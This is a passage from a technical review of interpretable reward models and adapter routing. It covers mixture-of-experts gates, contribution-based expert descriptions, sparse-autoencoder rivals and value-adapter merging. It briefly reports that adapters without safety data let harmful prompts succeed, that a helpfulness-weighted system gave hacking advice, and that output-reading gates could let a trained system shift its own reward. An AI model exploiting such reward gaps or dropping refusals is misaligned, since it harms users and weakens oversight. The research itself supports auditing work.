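| Accuracy | 70.7% | 72.9% | 72.6% | 70.2% |

About 41% of the test prompts are academic, so an expert with that label would reach about 41% purity if prompts were assigned to it at random. MiCRo's 50% is not far above this. The sparse MoE has much higher purity, and it is the only one of the three whose experts cover all four categories in every run. However, its accuracy is 2.7 points lower than the ordinary MoE's.

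Much of the lost accuracy seems to come from routing prompts to the wrong expert. In one run, the expert labeled "fiction" was also the most accurate of the five on academic and professional prompts. On academic prompts it was right 69.5% of the time but received an average weight of only 0.24, while an "academic" expert with 65.8% accuracy received 0.36. The labels describe which prompts dominate an expert's top 50, and an expert can also be accurate on many other kinds of prompts.

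Wang and colleagues also varied the three coefficients, with one run per setting. Four of the 27 settings show what each term adds:

| Terms in use | Entropy per prompt | Entropy of average weights | Correlation between experts | Purity | Specialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.556 | 74.4% | −1.00 |
| Sparsity | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.743 | 54.8% | −0.57 |
| Sparsity and balance | 0.087 | 0.984 | 0.782 | 43.2% | 0.06 |
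| All three | 0.200 | 0.986 | 0.011 | 85.6% | 5.77 |

The router in the third row makes confident choices and uses all its experts, so its log would look informative, but the experts' outputs are so similar that the choice hardly matters. Purity can also be misleading. The highest purity, 92%, came from a setting in which the router sent nearly everything to one expert. Purity depends only on each expert's top 50 prompts, and those can share a topic even if the expert's weight on them is tiny.

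The result also depends on the number of experts. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse MoE with 20 experts on the Reddit data. On the prompts that gave each expert its highest weights, that expert beat the others by an average of just 0.07 points.

The data were also poorly suited to studying values. Stanford selected SHP's pairs to reflect which answer is more helpful and advises against using them to reduce harm. Standards do vary somewhat between forums. AskHistorians, for example, expects answers to provide citations, so an expert that receives history questions might learn to favor sourced answers, but in the test it would be labeled only "academic".

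### Changing the weights by hand

Because a match between routing and accuracy is only a correlation, Wang and colleagues changed the routing weights directly and counted how many verdicts changed. They trained ten experts on RPR with the criterion written into each prompt, then removed the criterion at test time. For each attribute, such as humor, they picked the expert whose top 100 validation prompts most often involved that attribute. They set its weight to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and scaled the other experts' weights so that the total was 1.

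The starting point for the count is the model with this expert's weight at zero. A desired flip is a pair that the model then gets wrong and the added weight corrects. An undesired flip is the reverse. Suppose the expert favors the right response by a points, and the weighted average of the others favors the wrong one by b. The verdict flips when

w a > (1 − w) b, or w > b / (a + b)

With a = 2 and b = 1, a weight of 0.25 is too small and 0.5 is enough. At w = 1 the chosen expert alone determines the result, so the desired flip rate is how often it is right on pairs the others get wrong.

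For the sparse MoE, that rate was above 60%. Averaged over all weights and attributes, its desired flip rate was 4.2 points higher than the best alternative's, and undesired flips stayed low. But experts picked at random also flipped many verdicts, because experts in this model disagree a lot. Wang and colleagues found a further gain from choosing the expert by attribute, and that gain is the evidence that routing identifies an expert's role.

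This is the closest the study comes to experts that specialize in standards of judgment rather than topics. The training prompts made it easier by including phrases such as "provides a precise and succinct explanation", which indicated the standard to apply and which users rarely write. The intervention also tests only how the weights affect the verdict, not which words in a prompt produced the weights.

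### What twenty experts turned out to be

Wang and colleagues also trained 20 experts on pairs from preference-700K, a large combination of several preference datasets. For each expert, a language model wrote a one-line description of what the 20 prompts with the highest routing weights had in common. A second model judged whether each of 200 other prompts fit the description, and the researchers correlated these judgments with the routing weights. The average correlation, which they call description fidelity, was 0.38 for the sparse MoE, 0.29 for the ordinary MoE and 0.15 for MiCRo. On the top tenth of its prompts, each expert in the sparse MoE was on average 15.1 points more accurate than the experts' mean. This advantage was below 0.1 in the other two models.

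Five human annotators also found the sparse MoE's groups of prompts the most coherent. They rated its descriptions highest as well, but that difference was not statistically significant. The description of Expert 11 as handling software engineering advice fails, with a fidelity of −0.19. Prompts that fit this description tended to receive less weight than prompts that didn't.

Most descriptions name a task or a topic. There are experts for competition mathematics, code generation, summaries, legal questions, and cooking or home repairs. Two receive questions with a false or absurd premise. None has a description like "honesty" or "fairness". Three name harmful requests:

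| Expert | Description | Fidelity | Specialization (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | "harmful, illegal, or policy-violating content" | 0.43 | 7.97 |
| 13 | "illegal, harmful, or sexually explicit activities" | 0.62 | 3.35 |
| 18 | "illegal, harmful, or unethical activities" | 0.36 | 6.76 |
| 15 (for comparison) | "a competitive mathematics problem" | 0.42 | 32.00 |

Of the 20 experts, expert 13 has one of the two best-fitting descriptions and the lowest specialization. The router picks out harmful requests fairly well, but expert 13, which receives them, judges them only slightly better than the average expert does. The weights of experts 5 and 18 also rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.96. An auditor measuring how strongly the model reacts to a dangerous prompt would have to add up the weights of all three experts, since one could be low because another was high.

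These descriptions show that the model treats harmful requests as a separate kind of prompt, but not what it rewards there. An expert that favors refusals and one that favors detailed instructions could receive the same prompts and get the same description. Shen and colleagues propose a check that would distinguish them. They would run each head on safety datasets where the better response is known, and mask any head that gives unusually high scores to the rejected responses.

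The experts may also respond to a prompt's source. Shen and colleagues list SHP, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues and a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF among the sources of preference-700K. Cooking and legal advice are both SHP forums, and many of the harmful requests probably come from the other two datasets. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the experts partly mirror the structure of the training data. Testing the experts on harmful requests from a source outside preference-700K would show whether experts 5, 13 and 18 respond to harm or to the style of particular datasets.

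Wang and colleagues chose 20 experts. When they varied the number from 10 to 50, descriptions fit best at 30, while specialization fell steadily as they added experts.

### Adapting the router to a new preference

If experts judge differently, a new mixture of them might fit a user whom the original model serves badly. Wang and colleagues froze the experts trained on preference-700K and updated only the router, using Hedge and 50 examples of one RPR attribute at a time. Averaged over seven attributes, accuracy rose as follows:

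| Model | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse MoE | 46.3% | 72.1% | 25.81 |
| Ordinary MoE | 43.9% | 53.5% | 9.57 |
| ArmoRM | 42.2% | 42.9% | 0.63 |

Five examples were enough for a gain of about 14 points, and the benefit leveled off at around 100 examples. The largest improvement was on humor, where the sparse MoE rose from 30% to 81%. It started well below chance because its general preferences favored the less amusing response.

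The ordinary MoE and the sparse MoE have the same backbone, router and expert architecture, so the 16-point gap between them is good evidence for the training objective. The comparison with ArmoRM is much weaker evidence, because ArmoRM has a different backbone, heads and gate. Its accuracy also stayed the same on five of the seven attributes, which may mean that the update procedure barely moved its gate. ArmoRM's heads can follow a criterion given in the prompt, since Shen and colleagues measured 84.0% for ArmoRM on nine RPR attributes when they added the criterion there.

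The sparse MoE's advantage over the ordinary MoE also varies with the setup. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone, the sparse MoE gained 36.1 points and the ordinary MoE gained 21.5. With training data from LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbot answers, they gained 21.8 and 16.4 points and finished at 79.2% and 78.7%, respectively. In a test with five simulated users, the sparse MoE gained 2.5 points and the ordinary MoE lost 0.7.

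None of the 20 expert descriptions mentions humor, yet a new mixture of these experts predicts it well, so the experts must disagree about responses in ways that go beyond the topics they receive. Wang and colleagues looked at which expert gained the most weight for several attributes. For factual accuracy, it was the expert for summarizing or extracting information from a text, which seems reasonable. For innovativeness, it was an expert for questions with a factual error or absurd premise. That expert may well favor unusual answers, but its description doesn't indicate this.

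Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the descriptions. They also note that the three extra terms require tuning, and that the sparse MoE is about 1 point less accurate than the ordinary MoE on preference-700K. They warn that adapting to one person's preferences could bypass safety constraints. They did not measure this, but comparing the weights on experts 5, 13 and 18 before and after adaptation would be a natural first step.

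### Whether experts stand for groups of people

Shen and colleagues motivate their mixture by supposing that each label comes from one of K subpopulations. Ordinary preference data cannot establish that the trained experts correspond to those groups. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider a pair of responses on which anonymous labels split evenly. Half the annotators might firmly prefer one response and half the other, every annotator might choose at random each time, or every annotator might consider the responses tied and pick one only because the form requires it. All three cases produce the same data, and Saravanan and colleagues prove that they cannot be distinguished no matter how much of it is collected.

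Asking the same person twice helps. If two different annotators disagree with probability D_diff, and one annotator contradicts their own earlier answer with probability D_same, then

D_diff − D_same = τ / 2

where τ now stands for lasting disagreement between people, measured as the variance of their average answers on a scale from −1 to 1. With two firm camps, D_diff is 0.5, D_same is 0 and τ is 1. With random choices, both probabilities are 0.5 and τ is 0. Detecting hidden ties takes a further option to abstain. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a broad class of learning methods, which cannot estimate how much people's preferences vary from anonymous labels but can do so from pairs of labels by the same person.

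A mixture model assumes there are K experts and fits them whether the labels split because of groups, noise or ties. In SHP, for example, each label is derived from the votes of many Reddit users, so it doesn't record any individual's preference.

The same caution applies to a variant from robotics. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on comparisons of short robot movements, with labels from up to 100 annotators. Its gate weights four experts using a representation averaged over every state and action in the movement. Across six simulated walking and running tasks, robots trained with this model scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for a version with one expert. The advantage was negligible with labels from 10 annotators and grew as the pool became more diverse. Yuan and colleagues suggest that in one task one expert favors a stable gait and another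 favors forward progress, but they did not test this.

PrefMoE's gate reads the movement it is scoring, so the two sides of a comparison can receive different weights. Suppose one expert gives both movements a score of 4 and another gives both a score of 1. If the gate weights the experts equally for the first movement but uses 0.8 and 0.2 for the second, the totals are 2.5 and 3.4. The second movement wins only because the weights changed, since both experts score the two movements equally. PrefMoE therefore lacks the protection of gates like ArmoRM's, which read only the prompt and so keep a system in training from shifting the weights in its own favor.

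## Why a routing weight alone misstates an expert's role

The descriptions of the 20 experts came from the prompts that gave each expert its highest weights. But, as with ArmoRM's objectives, a high weight does not guarantee much influence on the verdict. Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps, and a reward model with two experts compares two answers. Expert A, which mostly receives cooking prompts, has a weight of 0.9 and scores the first answer 0.05 higher than the second. Expert B has a weight of 0.1 and scores the first answer 1.2 lower. A contributes 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and B contributes 0.1 × (−1.2) = −0.12. The total is −0.075, so the second answer wins. Someone who looked only at the routing weights would credit this verdict to A, even though A scored the first answer higher.

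During training, the mixture loss barely corrects an extreme score from an expert with a low weight, even though that score can decide the verdict. The loss averages the experts' probabilities, so an expert with a weight of 0.1 can move the average by at most 0.1. The finished model instead averages their scores, which have no limit. If B's score difference grew from −1.2 to −10, the averaged probability for the first answer would fall only from 48% to 46%, while the total score gap would go from −0.075 to −0.955.

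### Multiplying the weight by the score difference

In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang and colleagues describe experts by their contributions, using a method they call Contribution-Contrast, or CoCo. The signed contribution of expert k to a comparison is

cₖ = gₖ(x) (rₖ⁺ − rₖ⁻)

where gₖ(x) is its routing weight and the bracket is its score for the response that annotators chose minus its score for the rejected one. The sign shows which response the expert supports, and the magnitude |cₖ| shows how strongly. The signed contributions of all the experts add up exactly to the model's score gap, R⁺ − R⁻.

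Adding a constant to all of an expert's scores does not change its contribution, because the constant cancels out, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model. But the formula requires a gate that reads only the prompt, so it would not work for PrefMoE's gate, which can weight the two movements in a comparison differently.

Work on shrinking MoE language models uses similar arithmetic. *REAP the Experts* (2025) ranks experts for removal by the routing weight times the size of the expert's output, averaged over only the tokens that the expert processes. Ranking by routing frequency, or how often an expert is active, could remove one that rarely runs but has a large effect when it does. The REAP score is not always better, though. When *UMoE* (2026) compared ways to choose which half of each layer's experts to keep, the REAP score and routing frequency were competitive, and output size without the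 routing weight did worse. Output size also has no sign, so it can't show which of two responses an expert favors.

### Writing descriptions from pairs of responses

Wang and colleagues describe an expert using the ten validation pairs with the largest |cₖ|. They give GPT-5 each prompt with both responses, mark the response that received the larger contribution from the expert, and ask for the single most coherent pattern. The pattern can be a kind of prompt, a property of the response, or a combination. They tell GPT-5 not to treat duplicated prompts as independent evidence or assume that a high contribution means high quality.

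Descriptions based on an expert's contribution include what the expert rewards, unlike those based on routing. On the Reddit data, a routing-based description reads "Seeks practical next-step advice for a real-world problem, often legal or medical". A contribution-based description from the same model reads "Legal advice questions answered with statute citations and actionable steps". On preference-700K, one expert favors "Detailed, structured explanations rather than refusals or deflections". An auditor would want to know about this preference, which a list of the expert's prompts couldn't reveal.

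Other descriptions are less useful. Three of the 20 experts on preference-700K share the description "Exact adherence to output-format constraints". Two more supposedly prefer generic or tangential exposition to direct answers. This could be a real flaw in those experts or a mistake by GPT-5. Testing them on pairs where the direct answer is known to be better would help tell which.

Wang and colleagues also changed the training. The three extra terms of the sparse MoE rewarded confident routing, balanced use of experts and uncorrelated score gaps. CoCo applies the first two to each expert's share of the total contribution:

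c̃ₖ = |cₖ| / (Σⱼ |cⱼ| + ε)

where ε is a small constant that avoids division by zero. In the rice example, the routing weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have a scaled entropy of 0.47, which looks fairly decisive. The contribution shares are 0.27 and 0.73, with an entropy of 0.85, so the new sparsity term would penalize this comparison much more heavily.

The third term now penalizes correlation between the magnitudes |cₖ|. Two experts that apply the same standard to different prompts can incur little penalty, because their contributions are large on different pairs. This may be why several experts ended up with the same description.

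### Three ways of ranking the same pairs

Using one model trained with the CoCo terms on Reddit data, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of ranking each expert's pairs: by routing weight, by the absolute difference between the expert's two scores, and by the magnitude of the expert's contribution. That magnitude is the weight times the absolute score difference, so each of the first two rankings leaves out one factor. For example, a pair with a score difference of 3 and a weight of 0.001 would rank high by score difference, although the expert contributes only 0.003.

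The researchers then examined the top-ranked pairs, combining results from several cutoffs between 1% and 10%. Expert-model agreement is the share of these pairs on which the expert and the full model prefer the same response. The removal flip rate is the share on which removing the expert changes which response the model prefers. Expert accuracy is the share on which the expert prefers the response that annotators chose. The expert's advantage is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the other experts on the same pairs.

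| Pairs ranked by | Expert-model agreement | Removal flip rate | Expert accuracy | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.86% | 8.29% | 64.24% | 1.21 |
| Score difference | 85.59% | 7.51% | 64.92% | 6.58 |
| Contribution | 93.44% | 7.94% | 78.93% | 6.21 |

The first row is direct evidence that routing weights are misleading. The model's verdict goes against an expert on about 22% of the pairs where that expert has its highest weights. Ranking the pairs by the expert's contribution instead lowers this share to under 7%.

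Some of that improvement comes from how the measure is defined. A contribution is part of the total, so the total tends to have the same sign as a large contribution. Expert accuracy probably benefits too, because pairs with large contributions tend to have wide score gaps, where a model is usually more reliable. Advantage is less affected by this problem, and on that measure contributions do slightly worse than score differences.

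### Why removing an expert rarely matters

Removing an expert flips fewer than a tenth of verdicts under all three rankings. If S is the sum of the other experts' contributions, the total is cₖ + S, and removing expert k leaves S. The verdict flips only if S has the opposite sign to the total, which means expert k outweighed all the others combined. In the rice example, removing B flips the verdict and removing A doesn't.

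An expert can cause a flip only where it agrees with the model, so agreement minus the flip rate gives the share of pairs on which the expert agreed but the other experts would have reached the same verdict without it. With contributions, this is 93.44 − 7.94, or 85.5% of the top pairs. A description based on these pairs is therefore mostly about cases in which the expert agreed with the verdict but wasn't needed to reach it.

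Routing weights have the highest flip rate of the three signals, but it is only 0.35 points above the rate for contributions. Across five training runs, the contribution method averaged 7.23% rather than the 7.94% in the table, so the difference between the signals may well be noise.

High agreement can even be a bad sign. When Wang and colleagues removed all three extra training terms, agreement rose to 99.79%, but the flip rate fell to 0.02% and the advantage to 0.11 points. The experts had become nearly identical, so they all agreed with the model and no single expert made much difference.

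The training terms also account for much of CoCo's performance. The researchers trained another model with the extra terms on routing weights, which makes it possible to separate the effect of training from the effect of the ranking. The table gives expert-model agreement for each combination:

| Extra training terms act on | Ranked by routing weight | Ranked by contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Routing weights | 57.61% | 64.49% |
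| Contributions | 77.86% | 93.44% |

Changing only the ranking adds about 7 points, and changing only the training adds about 20. An auditor who applies the formula to an existing reward model should expect results closer to the first row, where removing an expert from the pairs to which it contributed most flipped only 0.16% of verdicts. The contributions on that model still add up correctly, but no single expert contributes much.

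Training is also sensitive to its settings. Halving the coefficient on the balance term reduced agreement from 93.44% to 60.15% and the flip rate to zero. Doubling the coefficient on sparsity had nearly the same effect. The flip rate also varied erratically with the number of experts. It was 0.06% with 10 experts, 7.94% with 20, and 0.50% with 30. Anyone who trains such a model on new data would need to check these measures again before relying on its descriptions.

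### Rivals that use sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to explain preferences without rated qualities. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model called SARM. They trained the autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using only the last token of each sentence so that features would reflect whole statements rather than single words. They then discarded the later layers, froze the autoencoder's encoder, and trained the earlier layers and a linear head on preference pairs. The reward is

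r(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ(x, y)

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. A feature's contribution to a comparison is therefore wᵢ(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻), the same product as in CoCo, except that wᵢ is the same for every prompt. The prompt can still influence the result through zᵢ, because the model computes its features after reading both the prompt and the response.

GPT-4o labeled the features based on texts that activated them. A feature labeled as harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and one labeled as ethical considerations has a positive weight. These labels need the same caution as ArmoRM's names, because one of the three sample texts for the ethics feature is a stock closing line that invites further questions.

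Zhang and colleagues also tested the feature most associated with safe responses by multiplying its weight by a constant. Rewards for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of rewards for all other responses, including the rejected responses to those prompts, stayed almost the same. The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 66.5 for ArmoRM, so this kind of interpretability need not reduce accuracy.

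*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents WIMHF, a method for explaining a preference dataset instead of a reward model. It converts both responses in each pair to text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning), subtracts one from the other, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has only 32 features, about four of which are active on a typical pair. A language model describes each feature, and a logistic regression estimates how much it changes a response's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length. On average, these features captured 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over chance.

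The results show a drawback of giving each feature one weight for all prompts. On LMArena, refusing a request lowers a response's predicted win rate by 31 points. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, a response that engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing loses 14 points. A model trained on both datasets with a single weight for refusal would have to compromise between these two standards. A gate could apply different weights if the prompts indicate which standard applies.

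Wang and colleagues compared both methods with CoCo and with their earlier sparse MoE, which they interpreted by routing weight. Fidelity again measures how well descriptions fit held-out examples, here using rank correlation.

| Data | Method | Model accuracy | Fidelity | Expert-model agreement | Removal flip rate | Expert accuracy | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-700K | SARM | 75.72% | 0.063 | 64.44% | 0.66% | 52.31% | 0.95 |
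| Preference-700K | WIMHF | 60.43% | 0.202 | 59.65% | 7.19% | 54.25% | −7.63 |
| Preference-700K | Sparse MoE | 84.43% | 0.264 | 87.92% | 0.64% | 78.28% | 17.84 |
| Preference-700K | CoCo | 83.55% | 0.357 | 97.40% | 1.29% | 94.40% | 1.68 |
| Reddit | SARM | 62.73% | 0.162 | 68.26% | 1.40% | 56.56% | 0.69 |
| Reddit | WIMHF | 65.47% | 0.232 | 62.62% | 8.94% | 55.97% | 0.52 |
| Reddit | Sparse MoE | 70.40% | 0.344 | 61.61% | 2.18% | 52.21% | 0.07 |
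| Reddit | CoCo | 68.64% | 0.421 | 92.91% | 7.23% | 85.09% | 3.24 |

CoCo's descriptions fit new pairs best on both datasets. WIMHF has the highest flip rates, perhaps because removing one of about four active features leaves few others to support the verdict. However, the comparison with the two autoencoder methods is loose, because their results come from single runs and WIMHF used its own split of the data. Movva and colleagues also designed WIMHF for subjective questions. They removed mathematics and coding prompts from their analysis because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct.

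The comparison with the sparse MoE is closer and does not entirely favor CoCo. On preference-700K, CoCo's experts were right on 94.40% of their top pairs, but the other experts were right on about 93% of the same pairs. The sparse MoE's experts were right on 78.28% of theirs, where the other experts were right on only about 60%. Ranking by contribution seems to have selected easy comparisons on this dataset, which show little about how the experts differ, while ranking by routing weight selected prompts where the choice of expert made a difference.

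CoCo also lowered model accuracy by 0.9 points on preference-700K and 1.8 on Reddit. The drop may depend on the backbone, since CoCo was 0.6 points more accurate than the sparse MoE when the researchers repeated the Reddit experiment with a Qwen3 model.

Five human annotators reviewed the top ten examples for each of five experts or features per method on the Reddit data. They rated CoCo's examples the most coherent and its descriptions the best, though they saw only five of the 20 experts. Wang and colleagues caution that nobody knows the true structure behind preference data, so neither the ratings nor the automatic measures can prove that a description is complete or the only one that fits.

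Annotators' explanations for their choices could serve as a partial substitute. Movva and colleagues had such explanations for one dataset but did not use them to train WIMHF. A language model matched 60.4% of the explanations to at least one of the four features active on the annotated pair, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The same test would work for CoCo, using the experts that contributed most to each verdict instead of the active features.

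## Routers that choose among adapters trained for different values

The reward models described so far score another model's responses. Gates and routers can also act on that model by controlling which adapters alter its behavior.

### Adapters and three ways to combine them

Most of these systems use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

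W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have only 16 columns and A 16 rows. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which makes it practical to train a separate adapter for each value.

A system with several adapters can pick one, average their outputs, or merge their weights. For a single matrix, averaging and merging are the same calculation:

W₀h + Σᵢ λᵢ BᵢAᵢh = (W₀ + Σᵢ λᵢ BᵢAᵢ)h

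Here λᵢ is the coefficient of adapter i. Across a whole network, merging adapters and combining their outputs give different results, because the layers also contain nonlinear functions such as ReLU. If one adapter gives a ReLU unit an input of +1 and another gives it −1, merging them equally produces an input of 0, and so an output of 0. Averaging their separate outputs, 1 and 0, produces 0.5.

The methods also differ in what they can log. A system that picks one adapter can log the name of the adapter used for each response, and a system that averages adapters can log a coefficient for each one. If the developer merges the weights once, before deployment, every prompt goes through the same model, so there is no routing decision to log.

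An adapter's name usually describes its training data or reward, which may reveal little about its behavior. Two adapters called "medical adapter" could differ greatly in how often they comply with harmful prompts. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for fields such as medicine and law on top of base models that had never learned to refuse anything. Harmful prompts succeeded against the resulting models 69.8% of the time, compared with 1.4% when the researchers mixed safety examples into the same training data.

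### A router over six correctors

*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that acts after a model has drafted a response. The router takes the prompt and the draft as input and scores six categories: profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behavior, violence, and general "harm". The adapter for the highest-scoring category then rewrites the draft. If the draft is harmless, the system can return it unchanged.

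Because this router's input includes the draft, it can respond to harm that a prompt-only gate could not detect, such as a slur in the answer to an innocent question. Logging all the scores along with the chosen category is useful because a draft that is both violent and prejudiced goes to only one adapter, and the chosen category alone would not show which category scored second.

The router's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 80% on three safety datasets. Even a router built on a 2-billion-parameter model matched or beat prompted models with up to 12 billion parameters. The categories counted as correct came from another model, Granite Guardian, so the score measures agreement with that model.

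The adapters' names depend on the same labels, because each adapter was trained on the harmful drafts and safe rewrites in its category. The name "social bias adapter" would also describe behavior if that adapter fixed biased drafts better than the other five do. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect this, because when two judge models compared corrected drafts with the originals, the base models without any adapter did about as well as the trained adapters. Sending the same biased draft through all six adapters would test the name directly.

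### Value adapters merged before deployment

In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one adapter for each of four values (instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness) and merged them into a single adapter. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Their data came from UltraFeedback, where every response has a rating for each value. They assigned each pair to the value with the largest rating gap between the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response leads by 3 points on honesty and 2 on helpfulness, the pair trains the honesty adapter. The adapter's name therefore describes what differs most in its training pairs, but these pairs can also teach it helpfulness.

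The merge works on one adapter parameter at a time. For each value, Kim and Lee use 128 preference pairs to estimate whether raising or lowering the parameter would move the base model toward the chosen responses. They keep the largest 20% of each adapter's changes and set the rest to zero. At each parameter, they add up the adapters' changes and drop any change whose sign is opposite to the sum's. The merged change is a weighted average of the remaining changes. The weights range from 1 to 2 and are higher for changes that agree strongly with the direction estimated for their adapter's value.

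For example, the honesty adapter might change a parameter by +0.4, the helpfulness adapter by +0.2 and the truthfulness adapter by −0.1, while the fourth adapter's change has already been set to zero. The sum is positive, so the merge leaves out the truthfulness adapter's negative change. If honesty has a weight of 2 and helpfulness a weight of 1, the merged change is (2 × 0.4 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.33. An auditor could save these weights during the merge, but couldn't use them to explain why the model treated one request differently from another, because they don't depend on the user's prompt.

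The adapters' behavior partly matched their names, since each adapter did best on the benchmarks for its own value. But the names didn't cover every value the training affected. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on two harmlessness tests rose from 37.0% before training to 58.0% in the final model, although no adapter targeted harmlessness. Kim and Lee point out that, in UltraFeedback, harmlessness correlates with the four trained values.

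Merging may also lose good behavior that the separate adapters had. Right after merging, the Qwen model's win rate on a chat benchmark was 0.3%, compared with 29.8% for the untuned model. A final round of training raised the merged model's win rate to 34.2%, and Kim and Lee found that ordinary preference training accounted for most of the recovery. Testing the four adapters therefore can't replace testing the merged model.

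### A gate as a probability over preference types

Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, extended DPO to several experts. Their experts are output heads on a shared model or separate copies of it, rather than adapters, but the method does not depend on this. The probability of a response y to a prompt x is

π(y | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) πₖ(y | x)

where πₖ is expert k's own probability and wₖ(x) is its weight. As in the MiCRo reward model, the assumption is that each preference label comes from one of several hidden types of preference. The weight wₖ(x) is the probability of type k given only the prompt. Once the label is known, Bayes' rule gives an updated probability:

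qₖ = wₖ pₖ / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ

Here pₖ is the probability that expert k assigned to the annotator's choice. If two experts have equal weights and their values of pₖ are 0.9 and 0.3, their updated probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. In MoE-DPO, a gate learns to predict these updated probabilities from the prompt. Mix-DPO averages them for each expert and uses the result as that expert's fixed weight for all prompts.

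A high weight in MoE-DPO thus means that an expert predicted annotators' choices well on similar prompts. During training, a developer can log w and q and check whether the gate predicts the labels. After deployment there are no labels, so the developer can log only w.

Bohne and colleagues tested Mix-DPO on film reviews by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with three heads and three kinds of preference labels. They report that the heads specialized, although the average updated probabilities only moved from 0.33 each to 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. Running each head alone is more informative:

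| | Positive sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0.616 | 0.396 | 0.263 |
| Head 1 | 0.720 | 0.394 | 0.213 |
| Head 2 | 0.632 | 0.342 | 0.267 |

Head 1 could fairly be called the sentiment head. Heads 0 and 1 tie on informativeness, and heads 0 and 2 are almost equal on grammar, so neither quality is specific to a single head.

The test of MoE-DPO used prompts for film and book reviews. The researchers first trained its gate to tell the two apart, which it did with about 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Continuing to train the gate along with the experts raised the sentiment score for book reviews from 0.709 to 0.734 and left the score for film reviews unchanged. Both groups of prompts called for positive reviews, so the gate did not have to choose between conflicting values.

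### Separate coefficients at every layer

*Evolutionary Soups* combines adapters inside the network. At layer l, the output of the feed-forward step is

o⁽ˡ⁾ = FFN(h⁽ˡ⁾) + Σᵢ λᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ Δᵢ(h⁽ˡ⁾)

where h⁽ˡ⁾ is the hidden state after the attention step, FFN is the frozen feed-forward network, and Δᵢ is the change that adapter i makes to its output. One small gating network computes the coefficients λ at all layers. Its input is different at each layer, so its output can be too. The coefficients sum to one, and some can be exactly zero.

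An evolutionary algorithm produces a population of gating networks, 20 for two objectives and 40 for three, and measures the average reward each earns on every objective. When a user specifies how much each objective matters, the system selects the network with the best measured result for that preference. The preference determines which network the system uses but is not an input to it, so a complete log needs to record the selected network as well as its coefficients.

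A toy example shows why separate coefficients for each layer can reach better trade-offs. In a model with two layers, the helpfulness adapter has an effect only at the first layer and the harmlessness adapter only at the second. The helpfulness adapter's coefficients at the two layers are a and b, and the harmlessness adapter's are 1 − a and 1 − b. The model's helpfulness score is a, and its harmlessness score is 1 − b. Using a single coefficient for both layers forces a = b, so the scores always add up to 1. Separate coefficients allow a = 1 and b = 0, which gives both scores their maximum of 1.

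Separate coefficients for each layer can produce every outcome that a single shared coefficient can, because they can all be set to the same value. Whether they can produce better outcomes depends on how much the layers differ. On a task that trades helpfulness against safety, replacing the separate coefficients with a single one gave one of the two worst sets of trade-offs among the variants tested, on both a Llama and a Qwen model. This is reasonable evidence that separate coefficients help, but the single-coefficient version also computed its coefficient from the prompt instead of from each layer's hidden state, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using one coefficient.

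The same freedom makes the gate hard to summarize. In the toy example, the average coefficient is 0.5 both when a = 1 and b = 0, which makes both scores 1, and when a = 0 and b = 1, which makes both scores 0. A Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers, so with three adapters a log holds 96 coefficients each time the gate runs through the network. A coefficient's effect also depends on the size of Δᵢ at that layer, just as a routing weight's effect in a reward model depends on the score difference it multiplies.

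The effect of the user's preference is easier to see. When asked for help hacking a computer network, the system gave practical advice if all the weight was on helpfulness. With equal weights it declined and suggested legitimate security resources, and with all the weight on safety it only refused. These responses are evidence about the selected networks as a whole, but they don't show what the harmlessness adapter does at any one layer, or whether it would behave as its name suggests on prompts unlike those used during evolution.

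### Comparing a gate with a quantity it never saw

Even without known correct coefficients, researchers can sometimes compute a related quantity and compare it with the gate's output. Arazzi and colleagues did this with a system that repairs adapters lacking refusal behavior. Two networks each translate an unsafe adapter's weights into safer ones. One makes small changes that preserve the adapter's expertise, and the other makes large changes that favor safety. A gate blends the results separately for each tensor, meaning each of the adapter's A and B matrices:

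W_c = (1 − g) T_small(W_u) + g T_large(W_u)

Here W_u is the unsafe tensor, W_c is the repaired one, and g is the gate's output. The gate's inputs are simple statistics of W_u, such as its mean and variance, and the position of its layer. The gate needs no prompt and runs once, when someone loads the adapter.

The researchers had also trained a safe version W_s of each adapter, so they could calculate how much correction every tensor needed:

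need = ‖W_s − W_u‖ / ‖W_u‖

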